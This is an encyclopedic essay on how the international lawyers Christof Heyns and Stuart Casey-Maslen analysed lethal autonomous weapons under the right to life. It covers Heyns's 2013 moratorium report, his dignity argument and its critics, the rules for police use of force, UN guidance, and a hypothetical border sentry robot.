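# Stuart Casey-Maslen and Christof Heyns on autonomous weapons and the right to life

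## The two lawyers and the law on killing by the state

Stuart Casey-Maslen and Christof Heyns are two international lawyers who asked what the right to life requires when a machine decides whom to kill. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Heyns (1959–2021), a professor at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, brought such weapons before the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. Casey-Maslen, who trained in ballistics as well as law, devoted a chapter to them in his 2021 book on the right to life. They agreed on most of the underlying law, but Heyns rejected full autonomy outright, while the 2021 chapter treats its effect in war as an open question.

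### Two careers

Heyns was Professor of Human Rights Law at Pretoria and directed its Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa. He was also Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions from 1 August 2010 to 31 July 2016, according to his last report to the United Nations General Assembly. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, a body of states, to report on one subject. His subject was broad, and the institute lists reports by him on police use of force at demonstrations, the death penalty, the protection of journalists, armed drones and autonomous weapons. From 2017 to 2020 he sat on the UN Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the Council and made up of experts who oversee how states carry out the main treaty on civil and political rights.

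Casey-Maslen came to the right to life through his work on weapons. He wrote his doctorate on landmines and holds master's degrees in forensic ballistics and in human rights law. He was head of research at the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian and human rights law, when the Oxford Martin School hosted the launch of his book on weapons under human rights law. He later advised Austria's delegation at the 2017 negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. After that he taught at Pretoria on a programme called Freedom from Violence in Africa, according to Fifteen Eighty Four, the blog of Cambridge University Press. He has since returned to the Geneva Academy, whose page *Stuart Casey-Maslen* now lists him as senior researcher and head of scientific projects there, and as visiting professor at the University of Johannesburg.

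Sources differ on who wrote the 2021 book *The Right to Life under International Law*, which matters for telling the two men's views apart. The title page names only Casey-Maslen, but the copyright line names both men, and the publisher's website credits both with individual chapters, including Casey-Maslen and Heyns (2021), *Deaths as a Result of Armed Conflict*. The best guide is the foreword Heyns contributed in January 2021, two months before his death. He called the book a "single-author treatise" and thought Casey-Maslen well placed to write it because he knew the laws of war, disarmament and ballistics as well as human rights. Casey-Maslen wrote in his acknowledgements that he could not have written the book without Heyns's guidance and "inspirational leadership". The book's arguments are therefore probably best read as Casey-Maslen's, shaped considerably by Heyns's thinking, though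 Heyns may not have shared every conclusion.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) applied a definition close to the one above to what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". He chose it partly because parties with very different views used it, including the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. For Heyns, the important element was that the robot has a "choice" about the target and the use of lethal force.

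Heyns sorted weapons by the human's role in decisions to fire. A person "in the loop" makes each decision. A person "on the loop" watches the machine decide and can override it. When people are "out of the loop", the machine decides and nobody intervenes. Heyns had little trust in "on the loop" supervision because robots often decide in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor may have no practical way to see. In those conditions, he counted the weapon as autonomous regardless of what its makers called it.

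A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because, as Heyns (2014) pointed out in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, operators on the ground decide whom to target and when to release the weapon. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside it, as long as the person who receives the recommendation really decides. Heyns's doubt about overrides applies here too. An officer who approves each name in a few seconds, without seeing the data behind it, is formally in the loop but may contribute very little to the decision.

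"Meaningful human control" is a proposed test for this problem that requires a person to exercise real judgement over a particular use of force. Writing the software and switching on the machine would not be enough, since both can happen before anyone knows whom it will attack. Heyns called this earlier involvement the "wider loop". The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify how much the person must know or how long they must have to think, so two governments could both accept it and mean quite different things.

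The Australian Human Rights Commission noted in a submission on new military technology that there is "no concrete definition" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. One advantage of this wording over Heyns's is that it avoids the question of whether a machine can choose anything.

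### The right to life and the word "arbitrary"

The right to life is fairly new as a legal rule. In *An Historical Introduction to the Right to Life*, Casey-Maslen traces its first explicit legal statement to the Virginia Declaration of Rights of 1776. It first entered a global human rights treaty in 1966, with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 6(1) of the Covenant provides that every human being has the inherent right to life, that the law shall protect this right, and that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." States may not suspend the right even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. By May 2021, the Covenant had 173 states parties. Some states, including China and Saudi Arabia, had not joined, but the right to life also binds states as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from their general practice.

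The main difficulty is the word "arbitrarily". Article 6 does not list the grounds on which a state may kill, so the lawfulness of a shooting or an air strike depends on what counts as arbitrary. In his 2014 report, Heyns read the word as meaning unlawful under international standards, and he put the burden of proof on the state that did the killing. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, a 2018 interpretation of Article 6 from when Heyns was a member, defines the word more broadly. Under this definition, a killing may comply with domestic law and still be arbitrary, because the word also covers inappropriateness, injustice, lack of predictability and lack of due process, as well as failures of reasonableness, necessity and proportionality.

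That difference matters a lot for autonomous weapons. If "arbitrary" means only "in breach of the rules on force", a machine that kept those rules as well as a good soldier would not violate Article 6 by killing. If injustice and inappropriateness count separately, a lawyer can argue that a killing was arbitrary because of how the decision was made, however accurate the shot. Heyns's argument from human dignity is of this kind. The Committee did not go that far. It wrote that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. It also wrote that states should not develop them and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law, a condition that a weapon could in principle meet.

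The right to life also includes a duty to investigate. Casey-Maslen compares the right to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, one looking forward to prevent avoidable deaths and the other looking back to determine whether a past death was arbitrary. A state violates the right to life if it fails to investigate a suspicious killing properly, even if nobody shows that its agents fired the shot. The investigators must be independent of those involved, work promptly and be able to determine whether the force was justified. The Committee also expects them to look into the responsibility of superiors and to establish the reasons and legal basis for targeting certain individuals. They can begin by asking a police officer for those reasons, but with an autonomous weapon they would have to reconstruct them from records, if the designers built it to keep any.

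### The sleeping suspect and the sleeping soldier

Two sets of rules determine whether a killing by the state is arbitrary, and they lead to very different conclusions. One covers law enforcement, meaning policing by anyone, including soldiers. Heyns's 2014 report cites an estimate that law enforcement officials killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about one violent death in 25.

The police rules draw on two UN texts, a 1979 code of conduct and a 1990 set of principles on force and firearms. Legality requires force to have a basis in published law. Necessity means police may use force only as a last resort, must use the minimum that will work, and may act only against an imminent threat, which for Heyns meant "a matter of seconds, not hours". Heyns pictured necessity as a ladder of force and proportionality as the scale that fixes how high an officer may climb, even if stopping there means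 the officer fails. If police can stop a fleeing thief only by shooting him, and he endangers nobody, they must let him escape. Police may not discriminate, and the state must hold them to account afterwards.

The remaining requirement, precaution, applies before anyone uses force. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the killing of members of the Provisional IRA by soldiers in Gibraltar. The soldiers wrongly but honestly believed that their targets were about to set off a bomb. The Court found no violation in the shooting itself, but it found one in the poor control and organisation of the operation as a whole. The ruling is relevant to autonomous weapons because it shows that people who plan an operation can be responsible for a death even if they did not fire.

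The other set of rules is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, which Heyns, Akande and colleagues wrote as evidence on armed drones for the British Parliament, sets out the main ones. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, such as checking who the target is, and, when in doubt, presume the person is a civilian.

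Proportionality means something different in war than in policing. A police officer has to weigh the suspect's own life, while a commander weighs the lives of nearby civilians but not the enemy soldier's.

If police find a man suspected of several murders asleep in his flat, shooting him would be an arbitrary killing, however strong the evidence, because he threatens nobody at that moment and they can arrest him. The Human Rights Committee reached a similar result in *Suarez de Guerrero*, a Colombian case that Casey-Maslen (2016) recounts in *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*. Police shot a group of suspected kidnappers without any warning or chance to surrender, and the Committee held that the state had violated the right to life. In a war between two states, however, the enemy may bomb a barracks and kill a soldier asleep inside. He poses no immediate threat either,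 but he may be targeted because he is a combatant, unless he has surrendered or wounds have put him out of action.

A third, awkward case is the sleeping civilian who fights now and then and has gone home for the night. The principle of distinction protects him again once he stops taking part. If he belongs to an armed group and fighting is his continuous function, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers that the state may target him on that basis, though Heyns and his co-authors describe the law here as less clear. A camera might show the same thing in all three rooms, so a weapon that selected its own targets would need another source of information about the man and about whether an armed conflict exists.

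### Human rights law in wartime

The International Court of Justice has held that the right to life continues to apply in armed conflict, but that humanitarian law determines which killings in the fighting are arbitrary. The summary of Casey-Maslen and Heyns's chapter on armed conflict divides the law in the same way. During the conduct of hostilities (the fighting itself), humanitarian law displaces the law enforcement rules, and human rights law adds the duty to investigate. Outside the fighting, the right to life has a larger role, requiring precautions, a legal basis, and necessity and proportionality for any use of force. A soldier who makes an arrest or controls a crowd in occupied territory therefore works under something close to police rules, even though he may lawfully bomb a barracks in the same war.

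The Human Rights Committee describes the relationship a little differently, calling the two bodies of law "complementary, not mutually exclusive". It says that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law is "in general, not arbitrary". In most cases this has the same result as displacement. But "in general" allows exceptions, and anyone who thinks that an autonomous weapon could comply with humanitarian law and still violate the right to life has to rely on such an exception.

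Heyns had a principle of his own that does not follow this division. His foreword to the 2021 book calls it the "protect life" principle: the only possible justification for intentionally taking one person's life is the protection of another's. He described it there as the guiding star of international law and as an ideal that is "still far too often breached". It does not fit the law of war, which allows a soldier to kill a sleeping enemy soldier without saving anyone in particular. The mismatch arises because Heyns drew the principle, in the 2014 report, from the 1990 principles for police, which allow officers to use firearms with intent to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Casey-Maslen also applied it to policing in 2016, giving the example of a suicide bomber about to detonate a bomb in a busy railway station.

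## Heyns's 2013 report and his argument from dignity

Heyns described his report to the Human Rights Council, A/HRC/23/47 of 9 April 2013, as a call for a pause. Governments that could build autonomous weapons said they had no plans to use them. Heyns did not find this very reassuring, because armies had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, then armed them once they saw an advantage in doing so.

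### The case for and against the machines

Autonomous machines differ from automatic ones such as household appliances, which work in structured and predictable surroundings. Heyns pointed out that an autonomous machine works in open, unstructured surroundings, so its actions may be unpredictable, especially if it meets other autonomous machines. He did not equate this with free will or moral agency. By his account, no state had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, but several systems already had some. The US Phalanx system detects and fires on missiles and aircraft approaching a ship, and Israel's Harpy finds and destroys radar transmitters. Samsung's guard robots on the border between the two Koreas had an automatic mode, though people still operated them.

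Heyns acknowledged that autonomous weapons have several advantages over soldiers. They react faster than people and can carry on when communications fail behind enemy lines. They do not kill out of revenge or panic, and he added that "robots also do not rape." A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, while a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. It can also keep a record for investigators. He noted that states might even have a duty to use the machines if they followed the law of war better than soldiers. His main worry about these advantages was that a government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. Total deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people.

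Heyns doubted that machines could reliably apply the law of war. To follow the rule of distinction, a weapon must recognise when someone is wounded or trying to surrender, and in many modern conflicts only a person's behaviour shows whether he is a fighter. Proportionality is harder because the military value of a target changes from moment to moment, and lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would do. He thought a weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

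It is also unclear who should be held responsible when a machine kills unlawfully. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known of the plan and did nothing, but he may not understand a robot's software well enough to foresee what it will do. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but many would lack the money to bring a case in a foreign country. Heyns argued that if nobody can be held responsible, using the weapon should be unlawful. He also listed possible remedies, such as naming the responsible person in advance or reviewing recordings of every lethal use. He therefore seems to have thought that lawyers might solve this problem.

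His last objection was that even if the machines obeyed the law and saved lives overall, it might be "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill. Heyns called this an overriding consideration, since better technology could not answer it. He thought a person has to make the decision and bear the moral burden of each death. A machine built to meet the legal minimum also cannot do better than the law requires, as soldiers can. In 2013, though, he mostly presented this as a question for states to consider, and his recommendations did not depend on the answer.

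### What the moratorium would have covered

In paragraph 113, Heyns asked the Council to call on every state to declare a moratorium, which would last until states had agreed on an international framework. At a minimum, each state would stop testing, making and assembling the weapons, would not acquire them or pass them on to others, and would not deploy or use them.

The moratorium fell some way short of a ban, since each state would impose it on itself, and only until the framework was in place. The framework could prohibit the weapons or allow some uses of them, although Heyns put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to deploy them.

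The list also leaves out research and development, so a state could have kept designing a weapon that it had promised not to test or build. Heyns noted elsewhere in the report that disarmament treaties sometimes restrict research, but he may have left it out of the list because, as he also observed, the same robots have civilian uses and governments are reluctant to interfere with science. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the British campaign group Article 36, nevertheless describes a moratorium on development, and Heyns himself later remembered the moratorium as covering "development and use".

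He also asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts from fields including robotics, military operations and philosophy. The panel would propose the framework and report within a year. He praised a 2012 US Department of Defense directive as a precedent for national restraint. The directive barred the development and fielding of such weapons unless officials followed special approval procedures.

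### The debate of 30 May 2013

When Heyns presented the report, he told the Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter," according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. This was the first time states had debated the weapons in an international forum.

Pakistan went further than Heyns and asked for a prohibition, arguing that nobody would be able to restrict the weapons once they existed. The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and would not support a ban, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council holds dialogue* (2013), an unofficial summary of the meeting. It also opposed a moratorium, and was the only state to do so, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*. Article 36 reported that Cuba and Sierra Leone supported one. The British position was a little odd, because the government had already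 said that its weapons would always be under human control. In Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), the group's director called the claim that existing rules were enough "meaningless and even disingenuous", since Parliament had not debated the subject.

Most other states took neither position. The United States agreed that the weapons raised important legal and ethical issues but noted that some missiles had been able to work autonomously for decades. China wanted further study. Switzerland said that states must never give up their responsibility for lethal force, and Germany wanted governments to be more open about how they assess new weapons.

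The United States, the European Union, France and Austria also doubted that the Human Rights Council was the right place to discuss autonomous weapons, and several of them preferred arms control bodies. Heyns replied that both the disarmament and human rights communities should deal with the matter. In practice the disarmament side took over. Brazil and France had suggested the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons in war, and its parties met on the subject every year from 2014.

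### Lawful targeting and responsibility

By 2017 Heyns thought the debate had advanced far enough for a firm view. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he asked whether machines can target people lawfully, who is accountable when they fail, and whether they should kill even if they do it well.

On the first question, he measured machines against people, not perfection. He imagined a kind of Turing test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether a person or a machine chose the targets. A machine that consistently did as well as people would pass. But he wanted somewhat closer scrutiny of machines than of the average soldier, because soldiers tend to be judged by sympathetic comrades and the law expects more from a medical specialist than from a general practitioner. If a machine killed someone in breach of the law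 of war, the killing would be arbitrary, just as it would be if a soldier had done it.

In Heyns's view, when a weapon seems to distinguish civilians from legitimate targets, a human has sometimes already made the distinction. A commander does this by sending the weapon into an area without civilians, and a programmer does it by loading one man's face into a recognition system. Heyns thought machines could apply distinction by themselves only in limited cases, and proportionality in even fewer, but he expected the number to grow. An objection based only on accuracy would therefore get weaker over time.

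Heyns argued that responsibility depends on control. Putting a robot in prison is futile, so a person must have had enough control over the attack to take the blame. Spreading the blame widely does not help much either, because "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is." Heyns worried that armies would respond to a wrongful death only by correcting the software. Because the right to life includes accountability, he thought this would change the meaning of the right.

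### Why accurate machines should still not kill

The third question concerns cases in which the machine hits an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully have shot, or causes civilian deaths that the law of war permits. Heyns argued that the killing could still be arbitrary because nobody had properly decided on it. He drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires people to deliberate before using lethal force. On this view, people have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they cannot give a machine that authority.

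Heyns compared killing by autonomous weapons with the mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object to laws that impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because no judge considers the particular person. Someone who programs an autonomous weapon also decides in advance, without knowing the particular people or circumstances. Heyns found similar reasoning in a 2006 judgment of the German Constitutional Court. The Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down to protect people on the ground, partly because the law violated the dignity of those on board.

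The comparison is inexact because a judge has a prisoner in custody and time to think, whereas an officer who orders artillery fire on a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and the law of war does not require him to. Heyns accepted part of this objection. He wrote that deliberation must take place somewhere in the decisions that lead to an attack, but not necessarily for every release of force. This makes his position easier to reconcile with ordinary warfare. It also makes the difference between the artillery officer and the programmer a matter of degree, which depends on how close the human decision is to the death in time and place.

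Heyns's deeper reason was dignity, which he understood as each person's right to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. An algorithm treats its target as an object to destroy and has no humanity to which the target can appeal. He conceded that people under attack in modern war seldom have a real chance to make such an appeal, but thought that even a small chance matters because it leaves room for hope. At present, force must be lawful and a human being must also think it warranted. A fully autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. Heyns gave the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. Human discretion also has worse results, and Heyns called soldiers' compliance with the law of war "appallingly low".

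He also thought autonomous weapons harm the side that uses them. Its people lose the chance to make a moral choice about killing done in their name. Over generations, they may lose the experience of war that makes societies want to avoid it. The leaders who founded the United Nations had lived through two world wars, and Heyns saw no reason to expect machine learning to produce a similar wish for peace.

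A ban could still lead to more deaths, and Heyns accepted that the number might be very large. He replied that human rights law does not always require the safest option. It prohibits torture even when torture might save lives, and it limits mass surveillance even when more surveillance would stop some attacks. In his view, the law protects a dignified life, not just biological survival. He added that machines would still make mistakes, possibly with nobody accountable for them, so civilians' right to life also counted against the weapons.

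The analogy with torture is probably the weakest part of this reply. Lawyers already agree that torture is wrong, whereas Heyns was trying to establish that autonomous killing is wrong. The civilians who would die because of a ban also have a claim to a dignified life.

Heyns wanted to prohibit only "full autonomy", by which he meant autonomy without meaningful human control. He set a fairly low threshold for such control: it might be enough for a person to program the weapon and have a real opportunity to override it. He imagined a weapon that enters a building full of civilians and, soon after its release, kills only the commander whom a human has identified. He thought this could be acceptable, and better than bombing the building. But if armies were likely to misuse the same weapon elsewhere, he thought it might still be right to ban it, as states had done with anti-personnel landmines.

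### Dignity in African human rights law

Heyns subtitled the article "an African perspective" because the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights expressly gives every individual a right to respect for their dignity. The European Convention on Human Rights does not list dignity as a right, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions it only in passing.

He relied especially on *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter* (2015), in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the body that oversees the Charter, interprets the right to life. Under paragraph 35, states should consider using new weapons in hostilities only if the weapons strengthen the protection of the right to life of those affected, and any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". The Commission repeated this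 in a 2021 resolution on artificial intelligence and robotics.

This supports Heyns's conclusion more than his reasoning. The Commission uses the word "should", although the same document says that police "must" remain personally in control of force, and it does not define meaningful human control or mention dignity in that paragraph. Its examples when discussing "dignified life" elsewhere, such as natural disasters, preventable maternal deaths and functioning health systems, concern the conditions in which people live. Heyns extended the idea to who decides on their deaths. He had also contributed to the document, and its preface thanks him in particular.

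### Three critics of the dignity argument

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity is the right concept. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports his argument that people use the word too loosely, sometimes for the whole of morality and sometimes just to express revulsion. He holds that dignity belongs to individuals, not to the human species, and protects a short list of basic rights, including rights against severe humiliation and against being treated merely as a means to other people's ends. Autonomous weapons may violate the dignity of civilians by making them live in dread, but drones may do the same. He is less concerned about soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out.

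This criticism applies to some of Heyns's claims, such as that the weapons would make the world "a bleaker place", but not to his central claim, because that concerns the particular person whom the machine kills. Sharkey similarly replies that each decision handed to a machine may wrong an individual. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), Birnbacher describes dignity as an open concept whose content grows in response to new threats, including technological ones. This makes it hard to reject Heyns's use of the concept simply because it is new.

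Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, agrees that autonomous weapons violate human dignity and supports a ban, but she objects that they are not unique in this. Chemical and nuclear weapons also cause terrible suffering, and one could say all war offends against dignity. Since people also disagree about what the word means, she would use the argument from dignity only alongside others. She is more convinced by the argument that the machines cannot understand human situations.

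Heyns could answer that he was objecting to the absence of a human decision, and a nuclear strike involves one. Landmines lack one to some extent, but this supports his case, because he argued in 2013 that it was among the reasons for banning them. Relying on technical failings is also difficult because engineers may fix them. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* puts the ethical argument first for this reason, and because an argument about protecting civilians suggests that attacking combatants with these weapons is acceptable.

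*Human dignity and autonomous robotics* raises the related objection that precise weapons which kill at once might be better for dignity than older ones that leave people to die slowly. This may be true, but it is an argument for precision, not for autonomy, because a person can direct a precise weapon too. Heyns noted that the same rocket kills in the same way whoever decides to launch it.

Saxon (2016) makes the most detailed legal criticism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden. He points out that soldiers have never owed their enemies a reason for killing them. He also thinks the argument confuses losing one's life with losing one's dignity, which courts usually treat separately. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an "outrage upon personal dignity", and the European and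 Inter-American human rights courts analyse killing apart from degrading treatment. Saxon thinks that how and why someone suffers harm matters, not "who or what" inflicts it.

He thinks it is the living whose dignity suffers. Human beings develop judgement by thinking about difficult decisions, and those who hand such decisions to machines give up part of what makes them persons. He expects the speed of autonomous warfare to make this worse, because it leaves commanders less and less time to reflect or intervene.

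The case law is a serious problem for Heyns, but not a decisive one. The courts were mostly interpreting separate prohibitions on degrading treatment, and none of them had to decide whether a killing is arbitrary if no human chose it. The German airliner judgment, which Saxon cites in a footnote, does connect life with dignity. Heyns also needed to show only that somebody must have had a reason for the killing, not that the victim is owed an explanation.

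Casey-Maslen and Heyns agree that giving a machine the decision to kill harms the people who give it up, a point Heyns included in his own argument. They disagree about whether the person killed also suffers a separate wrong. This could matter in court, because a family suing over an accurate and otherwise lawful strike could use Heyns's argument, but would get little help from a wrong done to the operators.

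## Research in Geneva and Pretoria, and the rules for police, 2013–2020

Heyns needed the argument from dignity mainly for war, where a soldier may kill a sleeping enemy. Police have to judge the particular person in front of them, so even without that argument, the law enforcement rules would rarely allow a machine to kill on its own. Heyns and Casey-Maslen both worked on these rules between 2013 and 2020, often through the Geneva Academy and Heyns's institute at Pretoria.

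### Who did what

Much of the shared work concerned protests. On 3 and 4 October 2013, Heyns and other experts met at the University of Pretoria to discuss human rights in assemblies. The Geneva Academy co-organised the meeting. The following February, the Academy announced both men as speakers on a Geneva panel about peaceful protest. The next day, also in Geneva, Heyns held a meeting of experts on the use of force by police to prepare his report of April 2014.

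Heyns had started working on robots earlier. While preparing his 2013 report, he consulted roboticists, soldiers and philosophers at Pretoria, according to the Pretoria institute's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014), and he later said he got some of his best ideas there. From 3 to 5 December 2013, he attended a meeting on drones and robots in Divonne, France, that the Geneva Academy organised with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

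The Divonne meeting was part of a Geneva research project by Casey-Maslen, Milena Costas Trascasas and Nathalie Weizmann. The Geneva Academy's *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* describes the project and its main result, Academy Briefing No. 8 of November 2014. Weizmann and Costas Trascasas wrote the briefing, so its conclusions are theirs, not Casey-Maslen's. They examined autonomous weapons under the law on when states may use force against each other, the law of policing and the law of war. They also covered the duty to review new weapons before use, and accountability under domestic and international law. Treating policing separately was fairly unusual, because governments were then discussing these weapons almost entirely as weapons of war.

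Casey-Maslen's own contribution is easier to find in two books. He edited the first, *Weapons Under International Human Rights Law* (2014), which started from the premise that human rights law is the main international standard for weapons in policing, prisons and riot control. Roy's notice of the book lists chapters by Casey-Maslen on police firearms, crowd control, armed drones and future weapons.

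Casey-Maslen wrote five of the eight chapters in *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law* (Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad and colleagues, 2018), including those on law enforcement, the right to life and international criminal law. Maziar Homayounnejad wrote the chapter on how fully autonomous weapons could comply with the rule of distinction. Casey-Maslen's chapter on law enforcement is about "armed unmanned systems", a term that includes drones with a human pilot. The book's abstract likewise starts with drone strikes and ends with autonomous weapons. Casey-Maslen was probably treating autonomy as one part of the wider problem of how police use force when the officer is somewhere else.

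### Heyns on police use

In June 2014, Heyns told the institute that he might have underestimated how quickly highly autonomous weapons would reach the police. He promised to deal with the subject in his next report to the General Assembly "because it is coming".

When Heyns presented that report in October, he gave examples of machines already on sale to police and private security firms. The institute's *A drone is not a cop* (2014) lists their uses as controlling demonstrations, guarding important buildings and hunting down escapees. Heyns objected even to machines controlled remotely by a person. He said in UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* that they "can hardly do" a police officer's job, which includes helping people in need and keeping force to a minimum. He thought autonomy made this worse and asked who would be responsible if something went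 wrong. Common Dreams (2014) reported that he also worried officers might rely on the label "less lethal" and stop asking whether they were using too much force.

Heyns set out the full argument in a 2016 article based on a talk he had given to governments two years earlier. He concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement, and he thought the case against them was stronger there than in war. One reason was that police have a duty to protect the public, while soldiers have no such duty towards the enemy. The other was that human rights law requires more personal judgement about each use of force than the law of war does.

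The duty to protect does not by itself rule out machines, since a government could say it bought a robot to protect people. The argument against machines therefore depends mainly on personal judgement. Heyns did not object to automation that leaves the judgement with an officer, and thought it could even increase human autonomy. But he held that officers who have more control must meet a higher standard of responsibility. For example, if software tells an officer that the suspect is holding a phone, the officer can no longer excuse a shooting by saying it looked like a gun.

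At the 2016 Geneva talks, Heyns and the Israeli law professor Eliav Lieblich both worried that a machine programmed for armed conflict might end up in a police operation, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. This would be dangerous because the machine would look for enemies when the law requires it to look for threats. In *Can robocop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules* (2016), Thompson Chengeta, a doctoral student of Heyns's, added problems already seen with armed drones. Chengeta expected states to use autonomous weapons across borders, where they dispute whether their human rights duties apply, and to be secretive about it.

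### Judging people one at a time

Maya Brehm, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gave the most detailed explanation of why personal judgement matters. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), the Academy's Briefing No. 9, distinguishes force against a category of people from force against an individual. The law of war sometimes permits force against a category, as with the soldier asleep in his barracks, and a machine that can recognise the category could lawfully use some of this force. Human rights law requires an officer to have a reason for using force against a particular person at that moment, and belonging to a group is not such a reason. Brehm concluded that the scope for autonomous weapons under human rights law is "extremely limited".

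She concluded from this that, outside the fighting in an armed conflict, a person must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" every time a weapon applies force. People must also be involved enough in the software's targeting to explain why it singled someone out. Her requirements for the fighting itself were somewhat looser. People must control every attack, though this control may be periodic if it is frequent, and the attack must be limited in area and duration so that they can notice changes and react.

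Her standard for policing is much stricter than the low threshold Heyns accepted for war in 2017. The two standards are compatible if the law requires more control where it requires more judgement. That would also explain why Heyns could imagine an acceptable autonomous attack on a commander in a building, but no acceptable fully autonomous police weapon.

Police arguably already use force against categories of people, for instance when they put razor wire on a wall, but the wire only injures people who climb it, and they can see it. In his chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, Saxon suggests a different line, between simple decisions and those that involve "complex and (often) conflicting values". He thinks autonomous weapons could comply with the rules for fighting a war, but that people should keep making the complex decisions. Policing involves many of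 these, so in practice his position is close to Brehm's.

### What reached the UN standards

In April 2014, Heyns suggested that the Human Rights Council appoint experts to write standards for less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and electric-shock devices. UN Human Rights published such standards in 2019 as *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement*, which came out of research and consultations under the Geneva Academy and the University of Pretoria. The guidance credits a group of academics, police, UN experts, campaigners and manufacturers with helping to draft it, but doesn't name them. Casey-Maslen probably contributed, given his links to both institutions, but the text can't be taken as a statement of his views. Heyns's influence is easier to trace because the footnotes cite his 2014 reports on precaution, necessity, proportionality and remote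 force.

Two paragraphs bear on autonomous weapons. One restricts the use of force at a distance, because distance makes it harder to assess a situation, settle it peacefully or arrest someone, and calls for "an appropriate measure of human control". The other covers weapons that deliver force by remote control, automatically or autonomously, which states should authorise only if they can ensure that the intended or ordinary use would comply with the law.

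This is weaker than what Heyns wanted. Both paragraphs use "should", which in this document marks a preferred course of action, while "shall" marks a requirement. The list of weapons that police should not use at all includes spiked batons, blinding lasers and directed energy weapons that cause serious injury, but not autonomous weapons. The list is not exhaustive, however, and other paragraphs use "shall". Under these, states must review the legality of each weapon before they buy it, and must not authorise one whose expected use breaks the law enforcement rules. Anyone who accepts Brehm's reading of those rules could conclude that autonomous weapons are prohibited.

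The Human Rights Committee was firmer in General Comment No. 37, its 2020 interpretation of the right of peaceful assembly. Heyns, a member of the Committee, led the drafting as rapporteur. The Committee said police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if these can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention. In a joint 2016 report on assemblies, Heyns and another Special Rapporteur, Maina Kiai, had recommended prohibiting such weapons. The Committee's version carries more weight, although its general comments do not bind states as the treaty does. The rule is also narrow, since it does not mention a drone that fires tear gas at a crowd on its own or protect someone who is alone.

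### An armed robot at a border fence

Suppose an armed sentry robot guards a border fence at night in peacetime. A man walks towards it with a long object that could be a rifle, a crutch or a pair of bolt cutters. He keeps walking after a loudspeaker broadcasts an order to stop. Brehm's briefing also uses a sentry weapon guarding a boundary as its backdrop, according to RULAC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a notice from the Academy's online project on armed conflicts.

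Someone first has to know which law applies. Guarding a border in peacetime is police work, even if soldiers do it. If war breaks out with the neighbouring state and the man is one of its soldiers, his side of the fence may become a battlefield and he may become a lawful target. A camera cannot determine which law applies, so Brehm gives people the task of working that out and changing the operation when different rules start to apply.

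Legality is fairly easy to check before anyone uses the robot. Parliament has to publish rules on force at the border, and the authorities have to approve the weapon for police use, and a lawyer can confirm both.

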